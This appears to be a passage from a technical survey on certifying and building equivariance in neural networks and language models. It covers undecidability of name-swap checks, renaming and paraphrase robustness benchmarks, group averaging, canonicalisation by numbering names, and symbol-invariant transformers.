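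The same construction applies to swapping two names. Consider a transformer that answers "yes" exactly when a text contains "Ana" but not "Ben", and its counts of other words solve a given equation. If the equation has a solution, some text gets a "yes" before the swap and a "no" after it. If it has none, the answer is always "no", so the swap never changes it. So no algorithm can decide, for every softmax transformer, whether swapping "Ana" and "Ben" ever changes its answer.

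This difficulty comes from requiring a proof about texts of every length, which most stability certificates avoid by starting from one text. It doesn't depend on an unlimited supply of names, because the example swaps only two. It also arises for stability, not just equivariance. If we replace "Ana" and "Ben" with "good" and "great", it is undecidable whether a transformer's answer stays the same whenever those two words are exchanged in a text.

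Limiting the length of the text makes the problem decidable, since an algorithm can then try every text. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows that, for a broad class of transformers, finding a text within the limit that gets a "yes" is NP-complete, like verifying ReLU networks, when running time is measured against the length limit itself. The problem becomes NEXPTIME-complete, which is much harder, when running time is measured against the number of digits in the limit.

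Rounding helps in a similar way. If every number in the transformer has a fixed number of bits and the information about word positions repeats regularly, a very long text must contain stretches that can be cut without changing the answer. So if any text gets a "yes", some text of length at most exponential in the size of the transformer does too. An algorithm can search all texts up to that length, although the search is usually infeasible in practice.

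Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study a simpler kind of attention, in which each position copies information from exactly one other position. They prove that deciding whether two such transformers always give the same answer is EXPSPACE-complete. An algorithm can decide this with an exponential amount of memory, and in the worst case no algorithm can use much less. Checking a swap of two single-token names means comparing the original transformer with a copy that has two rows of its embedding table exchanged, so the upper limit on memory also applies to this check.

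In their proof, they construct transformers whose size grows only moderately with a number n, but whose shortest "yes" text has at least 2^(2^n) tokens, which is more than four billion for n = 5. A transformer could in principle treat "Ana" and "Ben" alike in every shorter text and differently in that one, and no practical amount of testing would find the difference.

Chatbots complicate this further because they can write out intermediate steps before answering. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) concludes that transformers with unlimited intermediate steps can simulate any computer program. By Rice's theorem, equivariance is therefore undecidable for these transformers too.

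Real models have limits on text length and precision, so undecidability doesn't strictly apply to them. GPT-2 small accepts at most 1,024 tokens, which allows about 10^4,814 full-length texts. Trying them all would settle the question in principle but is impossible in practice. Worst-case results also don't rule out verifiers that sometimes return no answer, or models whose design guarantees the result.

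### Renaming variables in programs

Tests are much easier than proofs. Many use computer code, because renaming a variable consistently doesn't change what a program does. In a typical test, a model predicts the output of a short Python program for a given input. The prediction should stay the same when the program's variables are renamed, so this is a test of invariance.

In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) tested nine models on two collections of programs, LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval. In one program, they renamed the variable "arr" to "eAJMfVcq". SemCoder, a model trained to reason about code, had predicted the original program's output correctly on its first attempt but got the renamed version wrong.

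They report the share of programs that each model got right before and after renaming, and the share that it got right only after renaming. From these figures we can work out how many it got right only before:

| Model and collection | Right before | Right after | Right only before | Right only after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3, LiveCodeBench | 100.0% | 68.1% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-3, CRUXEval | 76.8% | 66.2% | 25.0% | 14.4% |
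| GPT-5.2, LiveCodeBench | 97.1% | 98.5% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.2, CRUXEval | 86.0% | 87.0% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 62.6% | 76.6% | 5.8% | 19.8% |

The change in accuracy can hide most of the instability. On CRUXEval, Gemini-3's accuracy fell by about 11 points, but renaming changed whether its answers were right on 39 percent of the programs. Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy rose by 14 points, which is also a failure of invariance. Part of the rise may be due to the method, since a program could have two renamed versions, giving the model a second chance to answer correctly.

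In these tests, renaming lowered the accuracy of only one of the nine models. The performance drops of up to 70 percent reported in the paper's abstract come from rewriting loops.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) got almost the opposite result in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, where they replaced every name in the CRUXEval programs with a random name from popular Python projects. GPT-5.2 fell from 99.24 to 75.75 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro fell only from 99.24 to 98.37 percent. The average drop across their 14 models was 4.3 points.

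Orvalho and Kwiatkowska made one change per program and let most models try again up to five times after a wrong answer, while Spiess and colleagues renamed everything at once and asked only once. The models' accuracy on the original CRUXEval programs also differed between the two papers, by 13 points for GPT-5.2 and by 22 for Gemini. Because gaps this large existed before any renaming, neither ranking of the two models deserves much confidence.

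GPT-5.2's drop may not be caused mainly by the renaming. When Spiess and colleagues tried a longer prompt that told the model to track types and consider errors, GPT-5.2 got only 76.17 percent of the original, unrenamed programs right. GPT-5.2 may have seen CRUXEval in training, so that any change to the names or the prompt made its answers harder to recall. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska raise the same concern about LiveCodeBench. Both models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

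### A score for consistency under renaming

Işık and colleagues propose a score, alpha-covariance, for tasks in which the answer should change along with the names. The term comes from logic, where renaming variables without changing the meaning is called alpha-conversion. To calculate the score, one renames an input in several ways, runs the model on each version, and undoes each renaming in the corresponding answer. If P is the number of versions and U is the number of different answers that remain, then

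alpha-covariance = 1 − (U − 1)/(P − 1)

An equivariant model always gives the same answer once the renaming is undone, so U is 1 and the score is 1. If every version leads to a different answer, the score is 0. Three names have six rearrangements, so a model whose six answers include only two distinct ones after the renamings are undone scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. A chooser that picks Ana both before and after a swap scores 0.

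Işık and colleagues measured this on formulas in linear temporal logic, which describe how facts change over time. Given the formula "a is true now and b is true at the next step", a model should produce a matching sequence of events: first a, then b. If a and b trade places in the formula, they should also trade places in the answer. With five names there are 120 versions of each formula, so an average score can be converted into an average number of different answers:

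| Model | Correct answers | Alpha-covariance, five names | Different answers out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary data | 98.23% | 91.80% | about 11 |
| Trained on data with names in a fixed order | 34.13% | 40.91% | about 71 |
| Same data, names shuffled during training | 97.96% | 98.86% | about 2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, a general language model | 24.33% | 62.34% | about 46 |

In the fixed-order data, the names always first appeared in the answer in the same order, and the model apparently learned to depend on that. Shuffling the names during training removed most of the problem. But the model still gave 2.4 different answers on average, so it wasn't equivariant, and the benefit shrank on harder formulas. When the training formulas had at most five names, the same kind of training scored only 25.57 percent on formulas with ten, which is about 90 different answers from 120 renamings.

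A model can score low even when its answers are correct, because many formulas have several correct solutions. The model trained on ordinary data matched the reference solution only 83.23 percent of the time, although 98.23 percent of its answers were correct. A model can also score 1 with wrong answers if it makes the same mistake under every renaming.

The score also ignores how often each answer occurs. If 119 of 120 answers agree and one differs, U is 2 and the score is about 0.99. If the answers split evenly, 60 against 60, the score is the same. This doesn't matter for a certificate, because a single wrong answer disproves equivariance, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how often renaming will change the result.

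## Systems that are equivariant by construction

After training with shuffled names, the logic model still gave 2.4 different answers per formula on average, whereas an equivariant model would give one. More shuffling might lower that number, but it can't guarantee exactly one answer. A system can instead be designed to be equivariant whatever weights it learns, and a few lines of algebra prove this for every input and every transformation.

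Equivariance by construction is the best argument against the view that equivariance is harder to certify than stability, because it holds for every input. No stability method gives a comparable guarantee for an ordinary trained network. Interval bounds, branch and bound, and randomized smoothing prove stability around one input and must be rerun for each new one.

There are three main ways to build such a system: sharing weights, averaging over the group, and converting every input to a standard form.

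### Shared weights

Take a layer with one input and one output for each of two applicants:

y₁ = p·x₁ + q·x₂ + c

y₂ = r·x₁ + s·x₂ + d

Swapping the inputs turns the first output into p·x₂ + q·x₁ + c. Equivariance requires this to equal the original y₂ for all inputs, so r = q, s = p and d = c. The layer then has three free numbers instead of six. The network for Ana and Ben did not satisfy d = c in its last layer, where one constant was 7 and the other 0.

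For 26 applicants, the same argument reduces 702 free numbers to three: one weight for an applicant's own input, one weight for everybody else's, and one constant. The programmer can store each number once and use it wherever it belongs, so training can't break the symmetry.

Layers that respect a symmetry also respect it when stacked. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation*, write out the proof for a network with one hidden layer. If g reorders the applicants and W₁ and W₂ are the weight tables, then

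W₂ ReLU(W₁gx) = W₂ ReLU(gW₁x) = W₂ g ReLU(W₁x) = g W₂ ReLU(W₁x)

Each step moves g past one operation. This works for the weight tables because of the shared weights, and for the ReLU because it applies to each number separately. A deeper network only needs more steps of the same kind.

Only some transformations of the hidden units give the same result whether they are applied before or after a ReLU. A change of sign does not, since ReLU(−1) is 0 while −ReLU(1) is −1. Chen and colleagues prove that the only transformations that do are reorderings, possibly combined with multiplying units by positive numbers. Reorderings suit names, points and graph nodes, but networks that respect rotations by any angle usually need other kinds of layers.

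### Averaging over the group

The second method works with a finished network f. It runs f on every transformed version of the input, undoes each transformation in the output, and averages the results:

A(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹ f(gx)

Here |G| is the number of transformations in the group, and the sum runs over all of them. To prove that A is equivariant, apply any transformation h to the input:

A(hx) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹ f(ghx)

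Now write m for gh, so that g⁻¹ = hm⁻¹. As g runs through the whole group, m also takes every value in the group exactly once. Therefore

A(hx) = (1/|G|) Σ hm⁻¹ f(mx) = h A(x)

The last step takes h out of the sum. This works if transforming the outputs before averaging them gives the same result as transforming their average, as it does when h reorders a list of scores.

Averaging makes the network with the constant 7 equivariant. At (7, 3), its scores are 11 for Ana and 0 for Ben. On the swapped files, the scores are 7 and 4, which become 4 and 7 after swapping back. Averaging these with the original scores gives 7.5 for Ana and 3.5 for Ben. For any inputs (a, b), each applicant gets 3.5 of the 7 extra points, so Ana's margin is exactly a − b.

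The proof works only if the sum covers a whole group. If the program left out some transformations to save time, m could take values that the original sum didn't include, and the two sums would differ. The program can use a smaller group, but then the guarantee covers only that group.

In *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) studied programs that play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. The programs played with partners that had trained separately, so a private convention such as "a hint about red means discard" could ruin the game. Hanabi's five colors are interchangeable, which gives 120 rearrangements, but the researchers averaged over groups of only 5 or 10. Averaging over ten raised the average score of one type of player from 10.53 to 13.62 out of 25.

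Another type of player had trained with all 120 rearrangements, and averaging still raised its score from 15.32 to 16.48. Averaging doesn't change a network that is already equivariant, so Muglich and colleagues infer that training on rearranged games had not made these players equivariant.

An equivariant player can still play badly. If a network behaves very differently under each rearrangement, the average can be close to random play. Similarly, averaging a chooser that always picks Ana gives each applicant one vote, so they always tie.

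The main obstacle is the number of runs. Averaging over all rearrangements of 26 names would take about 4 × 10^26 runs per question, and the method is impossible if the supply of names is unlimited.

### Choosing a standard version

Canonicalisation converts the input to a standard version, runs the model once on that, and undoes the conversion in the output. *Training or Architecture?* (Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) calls the rule for choosing the standard version an orbit mapping, because it picks one member of each orbit. For a list of numbers in any order, the standard version could be the sorted list.

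Let k be the transformation that turns x into its standard version. The system computes F(x) = k⁻¹ f(kx). The transformed input gx is in the same orbit, so it has the same standard version, and the way to get there is to undo g and then apply k. Hence

F(gx) = (kg⁻¹)⁻¹ f(kg⁻¹gx) = g k⁻¹ f(kx) = g F(x)

This assumes that only one transformation leads from x to its standard version, which isn't true when there are ties. If two applicants both have five years, sorting can put either first, and a model biased toward the first position will pick whichever applicant the sorting program put there. The system needs a separate rule for ties, such as answering "no preference".

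Gandikota and colleagues tested canonicalisation on rotations. They rotated each image until its brightness increased, on average, in a fixed direction, and each point cloud until its directions of greatest spread lined up with the coordinate axes. The last column of the table gives the share of test items that the network classified correctly at every rotation they tried.

| Data and method | Unrotated | Average over rotations | Correct at every rotation |
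|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 93.98% | 40.06% | 1.31% |
| CIFAR-10, random rotations in training | 85.54% | 75.99% | 44.71% |
| CIFAR-10, canonicalisation | 87.99% | 84.12% | 68.60% |
| Point clouds, ordinary training | 85.96% | 10.58% | 0.15% |
| Point clouds, random rotations in training | 71.87% | 72.85% | 28.86% |
| Point clouds, canonicalisation | 73.51% | 73.51% | 73.51% |

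For point clouds, the three figures in the last row are identical, as the proof implies. Training on random rotations and canonicalising only at test time raised all three to 78.45 percent. This is still lower than the 85.96 percent from ordinary training on unrotated objects, so invariance reduced accuracy on objects that were already upright. For images, blending neighboring pixels breaks the guarantee in practice.

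### Numbering the names

Canonicalisation works especially well for names. The standard version of a text replaces its names with n1, n2 and so on, in order of first appearance:

1. The program finds the names in the text and numbers them.
2. It replaces every mention of a name with its label.
3. It runs the model on the labeled text.
4. It replaces the labels in the answer with the original names.

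Suppose the text is "Ana has seven years of experience and Ben has three. Who should get the job?" The model receives "n1 has seven years of experience and n2 has three. Who should get the job?" If it answers "n1", the program returns "Ana". If we swap the names, the text begins with Ben, who now has the seven years. The model receives the same labeled text, so it again answers "n1", and the program returns "Ben".

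To prove this in general, let c(x) be the labeled text and let t be the table that turns each label back into a name. The system computes F(x) = t f(c(x)). A renaming g is one-to-one, so it doesn't change which mentions belong together or which name comes first. Therefore c(gx) = c(x). The label n1, which stood for Ana, now stands for g(Ana), so the new table is t followed by g. This gives

F(gx) = g t f(c(gx)) = g t f(c(x)) = g F(x)

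The proof assumes only that f always returns the same output for the same input. It therefore holds for a model of any size, even if its weights are secret, and for text of any length the model accepts. The names can come from an unlimited supply, including names that nobody has yet. Each question takes one run of the model, whereas comparing all versions of a text about five people would have taken billions of runs.

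With the labeling program around it, every transformer handles renaming correctly, so there is no need to check each one. This is consistent with the earlier result that no algorithm can decide, for every transformer, whether swapping two names matters, because that result concerns transformers that take the names themselves as input. The labeling program only copies names and compares them for equality, so data independence covers it.

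Merging synonyms in this way failed because chains of substitutes linked "good" to "terrible". Chains are harmless for names, because one renaming followed by another is also a renaming, and the correct answer changes with the names.

The labels must not already occur in the text with another meaning, and the model must not write a real name that it never received. If the model uses random sampling, renaming leaves the probability of each matching answer unchanged, but two separate runs may still give answers that don't match.

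No equivariant system can answer with a name that the text doesn't mention. Suppose a text mentions neither Carla nor Dana, and the system answers "Carla". Swapping those two names leaves the text unchanged, so the system must still answer "Carla", but equivariance requires it to answer "Dana". The labeling program therefore has to reject such answers.

### What numbering leaves unsolved

If the model always answers "n1", the system always picks whoever the text mentions first, which makes it equivariant under renaming but useless for hiring. Labels remove any preference for particular names but not for positions. Numbering wouldn't correct models that change their choice when two answer options trade places.

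Reordering the files is a different transformation and needs its own guarantee. With two applicants, the program could run both orders and combine the answers. Ten applicants have 3,628,800 orders, so it would take less computation to remove the names and sort the files alphabetically by their remaining text before numbering the applicants. The model's output might still favor the first file in the sorted list, but which file comes first would no longer depend on anyone's name or on who applied first. Two identical files would again need a rule for ties.

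Numbering can also make a system less stable. Suppose someone adds "Forwarded by Ben" at the top of the text about Ana and Ben. This irrelevant line changes every label in the model's input, because Ben becomes n1 and Ana becomes n2. If the model favors n1, it may now choose Ben for the job.

The largest practical problem is finding the names. The proof requires the program to mark the same positions before and after a renaming. A simple rule can do this exactly in source code or in a form with a field for names. Ordinary prose is harder because "Rose", "May" and "Will" are also common words. If the program recognizes "Ana" but misses "Rose", replacing one with the other changes which positions are marked, and the proof no longer applies. A neural network could find the names, but someone would then have to certify that it treats all names alike, which is the original problem.

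### One stream for each name

A model trained on the names n1 to n5 has learned nothing about n6. The Symbol-Invariant Transformer of Işık and Li addresses this by building the symmetry into the network. It gives each name in the input its own stream, a separate copy of the calculation. Each stream uses one embedding for "this name" and another for "some other name", so in Ana's stream the first marks Ana and the second marks everybody else. The network therefore never learns an embedding for any particular name.

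For the formula "a and not b", the stream for the name a receives "this and not other", and the stream for the name b receives "other and not this". All streams use the same weights, so adding a name requires another stream but no new weights.

Separate streams miss some relationships. For example, "b or c" and "b or b" both appear as "other or other" in the stream for a. The network therefore combines the streams at regular intervals. It uses the value from a name's own stream wherever that name occurs, and averages the streams' values at all other positions. Every stream can then use the combined version, which is how the stream for a gets information from the stream for b about whether b occurs twice.

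To produce an output, the network scores every possible next token. For ordinary tokens, it averages the scores from all streams. For a name, it uses the score that the name's own stream gives to "this name".

Theorem 4.1 in Işık and Li's paper states that the whole model is equivariant under renaming. The proof follows the streams through the network:

1. If a renaming turns a into b, the old stream for a becomes the new stream for b, with exactly the same content. A renaming only changes the order of the streams.
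2. Every stream goes through the same calculation, so its position in the order doesn't affect its result.
3. An average doesn't depend on the order of the numbers. The positions that take their value from one stream still take it from the matching stream.
4. The score that a had before is now the score of b, so the output changes in the same way as the input.

This combines the first two methods, shared weights and averaging, without the computation that averaging usually requires. Ten names can be rearranged in 3,628,800 ways, but this method uses only ten streams.

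Işık and Li tested the design on the temporal formulas from the last section and on propositional logic, where the model has to choose true or false for each name so that a formula comes out true. They trained four models on data with the names in a fixed order. GPT-5.2 had no such training and saw only four examples. These are the results for propositional logic, with the alpha-covariance score for consistency under renaming:

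| Model | Correct answers | Alpha-covariance, three names | Alpha-covariance, five names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 41.57% | 14.96% | 10.65% |
| Names shuffled during training | 93.85% | 99.56% | 93.23% |
| Random embeddings | 93.25% | 99.23% | 92.98% |
| Symbol-Invariant Transformer | 98.03% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.73% | 42.97% | 1.03% |

GPT-5.2 answered almost every formula correctly, yet with five names it gave about 119 different answers to 120 renamings. Most formulas have many solutions, so a different answer can still be correct. The accuracy and consistency figures also come from different settings, because Işık and Li turned off the model's reasoning for the consistency test to save money. Still, the results show that a model can be accurate but far from equivariant.

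The built-in symmetry also helped when data was scarce. Trained on a tenth of the usual examples, the Symbol-Invariant Transformer solved 70.43 percent of the propositional formulas, compared with 63.26 percent for an ordinary transformer.

Işık and colleagues earlier proposed random embeddings, in which each name's embedding has a learned part shared by all names and a random part that tells them apart. The program draws new random parts throughout training, so the model can't learn a meaning for any of them. But in any one run, Ana and Ben have different random numbers, so swapping the names gives the network a different input, and nothing in the design forces the two outputs to match. If the program drew new numbers for each question, changing the names in a question and its answer would leave the answer's probability the same, but individual answers could still differ.

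The difference grows with more names. On temporal formulas with ten names, after training on at most five, random embeddings scored 28.34 percent for consistency, or about 86 different answers to 120 renamings. Accuracy depends more on the task. On a test set of propositional formulas with up to ten names, Işık and colleagues reported 77.70 percent correct for random embeddings, and Işık and Li later reported 95.05 percent for their design. On temporal formulas, random embeddings scored 90.76 percent and the later design 90.47 percent, so the exact guarantee did not improve accuracy there.

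The running time grows in proportion to the number of names. Each propositional formula took 3.38 milliseconds with the fewest names and 5.13 with ten. On temporal formulas, going from five names to ten raised memory use from 1.9 to 3.9 gigabytes, in models with fewer than three million parameters. Işık and Li acknowledge that the method would be impractical with hundreds of names, which are common in large computer programs. Dropping some streams could help, as long as the choice of streams doesn't depend on which names they belong to.

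An existing transformer can also be made symbol-invariant. Işık and Li took one that handled five names, used its embedding of "a" for "this name" and its embedding of "b" for "some other name", and trained it further. After one pass through the training data, its accuracy on temporal formulas with five names had fallen from 97.96 to 94.75 percent, but it could now handle ten names, with 92.44 percent accuracy. On propositional logic, the same conversion lowered accuracy by eight points, and accuracy with ten names was only 67.17 percent. The converted models didn't combine their streams, and combining them matters more for propositional logic. Nobody has yet shown that the conversion works for a large language model.

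### Does symmetry make a network weaker?

Sharing weights removes some of the functions that a network of a given size could otherwise compute. Suppose a network with a single ReLU unit and no bias terms has to compute |x|, where x is either 1 or −1. ReLU(x) is right at 1 and off by 1 at −1, so its average squared error is 0.5. An invariant network has to return the same value for both inputs. A single unit always returns zero for one of them, so the invariant network must return zero for both, and the average squared error rises to 1.

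The two-unit network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x| everywhere and is invariant to changing the sign of x. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for networks with one hidden layer. If the target is invariant and the data have the same symmetry, an invariant network with |G| times as many units can match the best unrestricted one, where |G| is the size of the symmetry group (2 in this example). The extra units don't give the network more freedom to overfit, because they share their weights with the original ones.

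For 26 names, |G| is about 4 × 10^26, so that guarantee is useless in practice. But the guarantee gives only an upper limit on the size needed, and the Symbol-Invariant Transformer did better than the ordinary ones in the table with smaller embeddings. The objection also doesn't apply to canonicalisation in the same way. If the right rule s is equivariant, a model that computes s still computes s inside the labeling program, because k⁻¹ s(kx) = s(x).

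### The wrong symmetry

A much more serious problem arises when the task lacks the symmetry the designer built in. Turning a 6 upside down gives a 9, so a classifier that ignores half-turns must give both the same label. If sixes and nines each make up a tenth of the data and a half-turn maps one group exactly onto the other, the classifier will get at least a tenth of all digits wrong, however much it trains.

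*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a formula for invariant classifiers. The classifier can give only one label to each orbit, so its best choice is the label that covers the most data there. It misclassifies the rest of the orbit's data, and adding up these errors over all orbits gives the lowest possible error rate. In one of the paper's examples, one orbit contains two inputs with different labels, which make up 30 and 40 percent of the data. The other orbit needs only one label and adds no error, so the lowest possible error rate is 30 percent.

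The same limit applies to the question "Whose name comes first in the alphabet?" After the names are numbered, the text looks the same whether it mentions Ana or Ben first. The model must give the same answer, "n1" or "n2", in both cases, so it is wrong half the time if the two cases are equally common.

Sometimes a symmetry connects real inputs to ones that never occur, such as an upside-down 4. Wang and colleagues prove that this can do harm, though they report that earlier work found it could also help.

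### Names that carry information

Names also help readers understand a text. Most readers would assume that "she" is Ana in "Ana told Ben that she had been promoted", but they couldn't tell if the names were replaced with n1 and n2. Famous names carry even more information. If n1 replaces "Marie Curie", a model can't determine where she was born.

One solution is to keep the relevant facts in the labels, as in "woman 1" and "man 1". The guarantee then covers only renamings that replace women's names with women's names and men's with men's. It no longer covers swapping Ana and Ben, so the system could again favor women, as the models in Rozado's experiment did. Someone has to decide which facts the task needs, and each fact kept in the labels narrows the guarantee.

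The designer can also leave some names unchanged. Işık and Li divide the vocabulary into interchangeable tokens and tokens with a fixed identity, so a system could replace the applicants' names with numbers but keep "Marie Curie". In logic and programming, the rules of the language determine which names are interchangeable. In other settings, people may have to list the interchangeable names by hand, which Işık and colleagues count as a limitation of their method.

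### From the proof to the running program

Theorem 4.1 treats a renaming as replacing one token with another, so it doesn't cover names that a language model splits into several tokens. The simplest fix is to replace each name with a single special token before the text reaches the model. Numbering the names also works, because the model receives the same labels whether the names are short or long.

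Rounding is a subtler problem, because it can make a sum depend on the order of the numbers. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 gives 0.6. A renaming changes the order of the streams, so it can change the last digit of a score. If two tokens are almost tied, that could change which one the model picks, which can change all the text that follows.

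Işık and Li mention rounding as an exception when they describe their model as deterministic. They measured 100.0 percent consistency on 1,000 test formulas, so rounding rarely matters in practice, although a few mismatches would still round to that figure. Sorting the numbers before adding them would remove this error, because the computer would then add them in the same order after every renaming.

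Canonicalisation avoids the rounding problem for names, because the model receives the same text before and after a renaming. But the running program still has to give the same output each time it receives the same text. Some systems process several users' questions in a batch and may add numbers in a different order depending on how many questions are in the batch. Operators of these systems have to fix the order of the calculations or store the first answer and reuse it.

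## Paraphrases and the limits of sampling

Numbering the names works because a program can identify exactly which texts differ only in their names. People would like the same guarantee for paraphrases, so that "Who should get the job?" and "Which of the two would you hire?" lead to the same choice. But no program can identify exactly which sentences mean the same thing, and it isn't obvious that paraphrases form a group.

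### A group without a rule

Suppose for now that sameness of meaning is exact. Then every sentence means the same as itself. If A means the same as B, then B means the same as A. If A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. Sameness of meaning is therefore an equivalence relation, which sorts all sentences into classes that don't overlap.

The reversible maps from sentences to sentences that keep each sentence in its class form a group, because they include the identity, the inverse of each map and the composition of any two. The orbits of this group are exactly the classes, since for any two sentences in a class, the group contains a map that swaps them and leaves all other sentences unchanged. A model would be stable under paraphrase exactly when it was invariant under this group.

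Technically, then, paraphrase would be a symmetry. This is of limited use, because the same construction works for any way of grouping sentences, such as by number of letters. The rule "exchange Ana and Ben" is short and applies to texts that nobody has written yet, whereas maps that exchange paraphrases must be listed one by one, by someone who already knows which sentences are paraphrases. Canonicalisation has the same problem, since a program must identify a sentence's class before it can replace the sentence with the standard member of that class.

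Computer programs show that an exact definition isn't enough. Two programs either give the same output for every input or they don't, so "does the same thing" is an equivalence relation. But by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide it for every pair of programs. Renaming variables is a small part of the group of transformations that preserve what a program does, and that part has a simple rule.

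### Small steps in meaning

For ordinary sentences, people judge whether two wordings are close enough, and "close enough" is not transitive. Consider a leaflet about some tablets:

1. You must take the tablets with food.
2. You need to take the tablets with food.
3. You should take the tablets with food.
4. We recommend taking the tablets with food.
5. We suggest taking the tablets with food.
6. You may want to take the tablets with food.
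7. You can take the tablets with food if you like.

Many readers would accept each sentence as a paraphrase of the one before it, but the list starts with a requirement and ends with an option. A model asked whether food is required should answer "yes" for sentence 1 and "no" for sentence 7, so its answer must change between two neighboring sentences. If neighbors count as paraphrases, no model can answer correctly at both ends of the list and also keep its answer the same under every paraphrase.

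Judged paraphrase is therefore not an equivalence relation, so it has no equivalence classes that could serve as orbits. Treating everything reachable by a chain of small steps as equivalent would merge "must" with "can", much as chains of synonyms merged "good" with "terrible".

*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) states a condition under which a paraphrasing program would behave as if exact classes existed. Let T(x) be the distribution of rewordings the program produces for x. The condition, distributional closedness, is that T(x′) = T(x) for practically every rewording x′ the program can produce from x. Rewording a rewording then gives the same results, with the same probabilities, as rewording the original.

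A program meets this condition if it draws from the same fixed list for every wording of a question. A program that moves one step up or down the leaflet list does not, because it can reach only sentence 2 from sentence 1, but can reach sentences 1 and 3 from sentence 2. A language model that stays close to the wording it is given probably fails in the same way.

If the condition held, voting, the counterpart of averaging over a group, would give exact stability. The system would reword each question many times, ask the model every version, and return the most common answer. Since x and x′ would have the same distribution of rewordings, each answer would have the same probability for both.

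An approximate version works like randomized smoothing. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of outcomes. If T(x) and T(x′) are at most r apart, each answer's share of the vote differs by at most r, so an answer that leads by more than 2r stays ahead. With r at 0.1, a lead of 70 percent to 30 percent shrinks at worst to 60 to 40. It is hard to prove a limit on r for every rewording that a user might write.

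Xin and colleagues use the condition for a different guarantee. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that the right one will be in the set for a chosen share of questions, such as 95 percent. It sets its threshold using questions with known answers. The guarantee can fail if users reword their questions but the ones used to set the threshold keep their original wording. Xin and colleagues average the model's scores over several rewordings of every question, which restores the guarantee if the rewording program is distributionally closed. They also bound how much the guarantee weakens when it is not.

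On seven multiple-choice benchmarks, the share of sets that contained the right answer was generally near the target, even when only the new questions were reworded. The sets were up to two to four times smaller than those based on the model's raw probabilities, but most of the reduction came from a small classifier trained on the model's internal states. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so the set can change with the wording as long as sets contain the right answer often enough.

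### When the answer should change

Some rewordings should change the answer. With two applicants, "Who should get the job?" and "Who should be turned down?" should have different answers. If a question labels Ana as option A and Ben as option B, swapping the labels should change the letter in the answer but not the person chosen.

Reorderings of a list of options are easier to specify than paraphrases, because they form a group with a simple rule. Four options have 24 orders, so 24 runs can check every order for one question if the model has no randomness. Paraphrases should leave the answer unchanged, but there is no complete list of them, so no number of runs can check them all.

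Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing, a method that T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to know. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 still knows that it equals the sine of π − 1.3, so if a program's results for the two differ by more than rounding error, the program has a bug. CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language systems, includes invariance tests, where the output should stay the same, and directional tests, where it should move in a known direction. Neither kind of test needs an answer key, but passing them does not certify the system's behavior.

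Even reordering a short list can wrongly change a model's answer. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered whether the set "Hearts, Clubs, Spades" contained the word "East", but answered incorrectly when the last two suits were swapped. Such inconsistencies affected only a few percent of the questions, but the questions were extremely simple.

A test that tries only some orders can miss many unstable answers. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of a model that chooses among listed options, measured how many it would miss:

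| Options | Orders in the full test | Unstable questions found with two orders | With four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 77% | – |
| 5 | 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 12 | 6 | 48% | 82% |

If only one of five orders changes the answer, two random orders include it 40 percent of the time. The true miss rate for 12 options is probably higher than the rate in the table, because the full test covered only six of the 479,001,600 possible orders, and a question counted as stable if its answer stayed the same in those six.

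In the same study, the base model was right 41.6 percent of the time on questions where its choice depended on the order of the options and 78.6 percent on the others. Hard questions can cause both errors and order effects, so removing order effects would not necessarily make a model more accurate. A model can also choose the same wrong option every time. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) tested several ways of asking multiple-choice questions and found that order sensitivity can fall without any gain in accuracy. It counted a question as unstable if the model's choice, translated back to the original order, differed across rotations of the list. Rotations cover only four of the 24 possible orders of four options, so this count is also a lower limit.

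### How much wording matters

Paraphrase experiments need a way to keep the meaning fixed. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions and discarded versions that shared 80 percent or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining version asked for exactly the same information. A second model checked that the original and the new version implied each other, with a score of at least 0.75. People reviewed about 1,250 of the resulting pairs and agreed that the two questions asked the same thing in 92 to 98 percent of them, depending on the dataset.

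Thirteen models answered the questions with randomness turned off. Two of the four datasets test factual knowledge and two test mathematics. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, but the answers to individual questions changed much more. For up to 23 percent of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings. Up to 47 percent of questions had conflicting results for different wordings.

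An average score can hide how a model's results depend on wording. GPT-3.5 correctly answered 52.3 percent of the original questions in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When scored by its most common result across the wordings of each question, it got 52.7 percent. But for 30.8 percent of the questions, its results changed with the wording.

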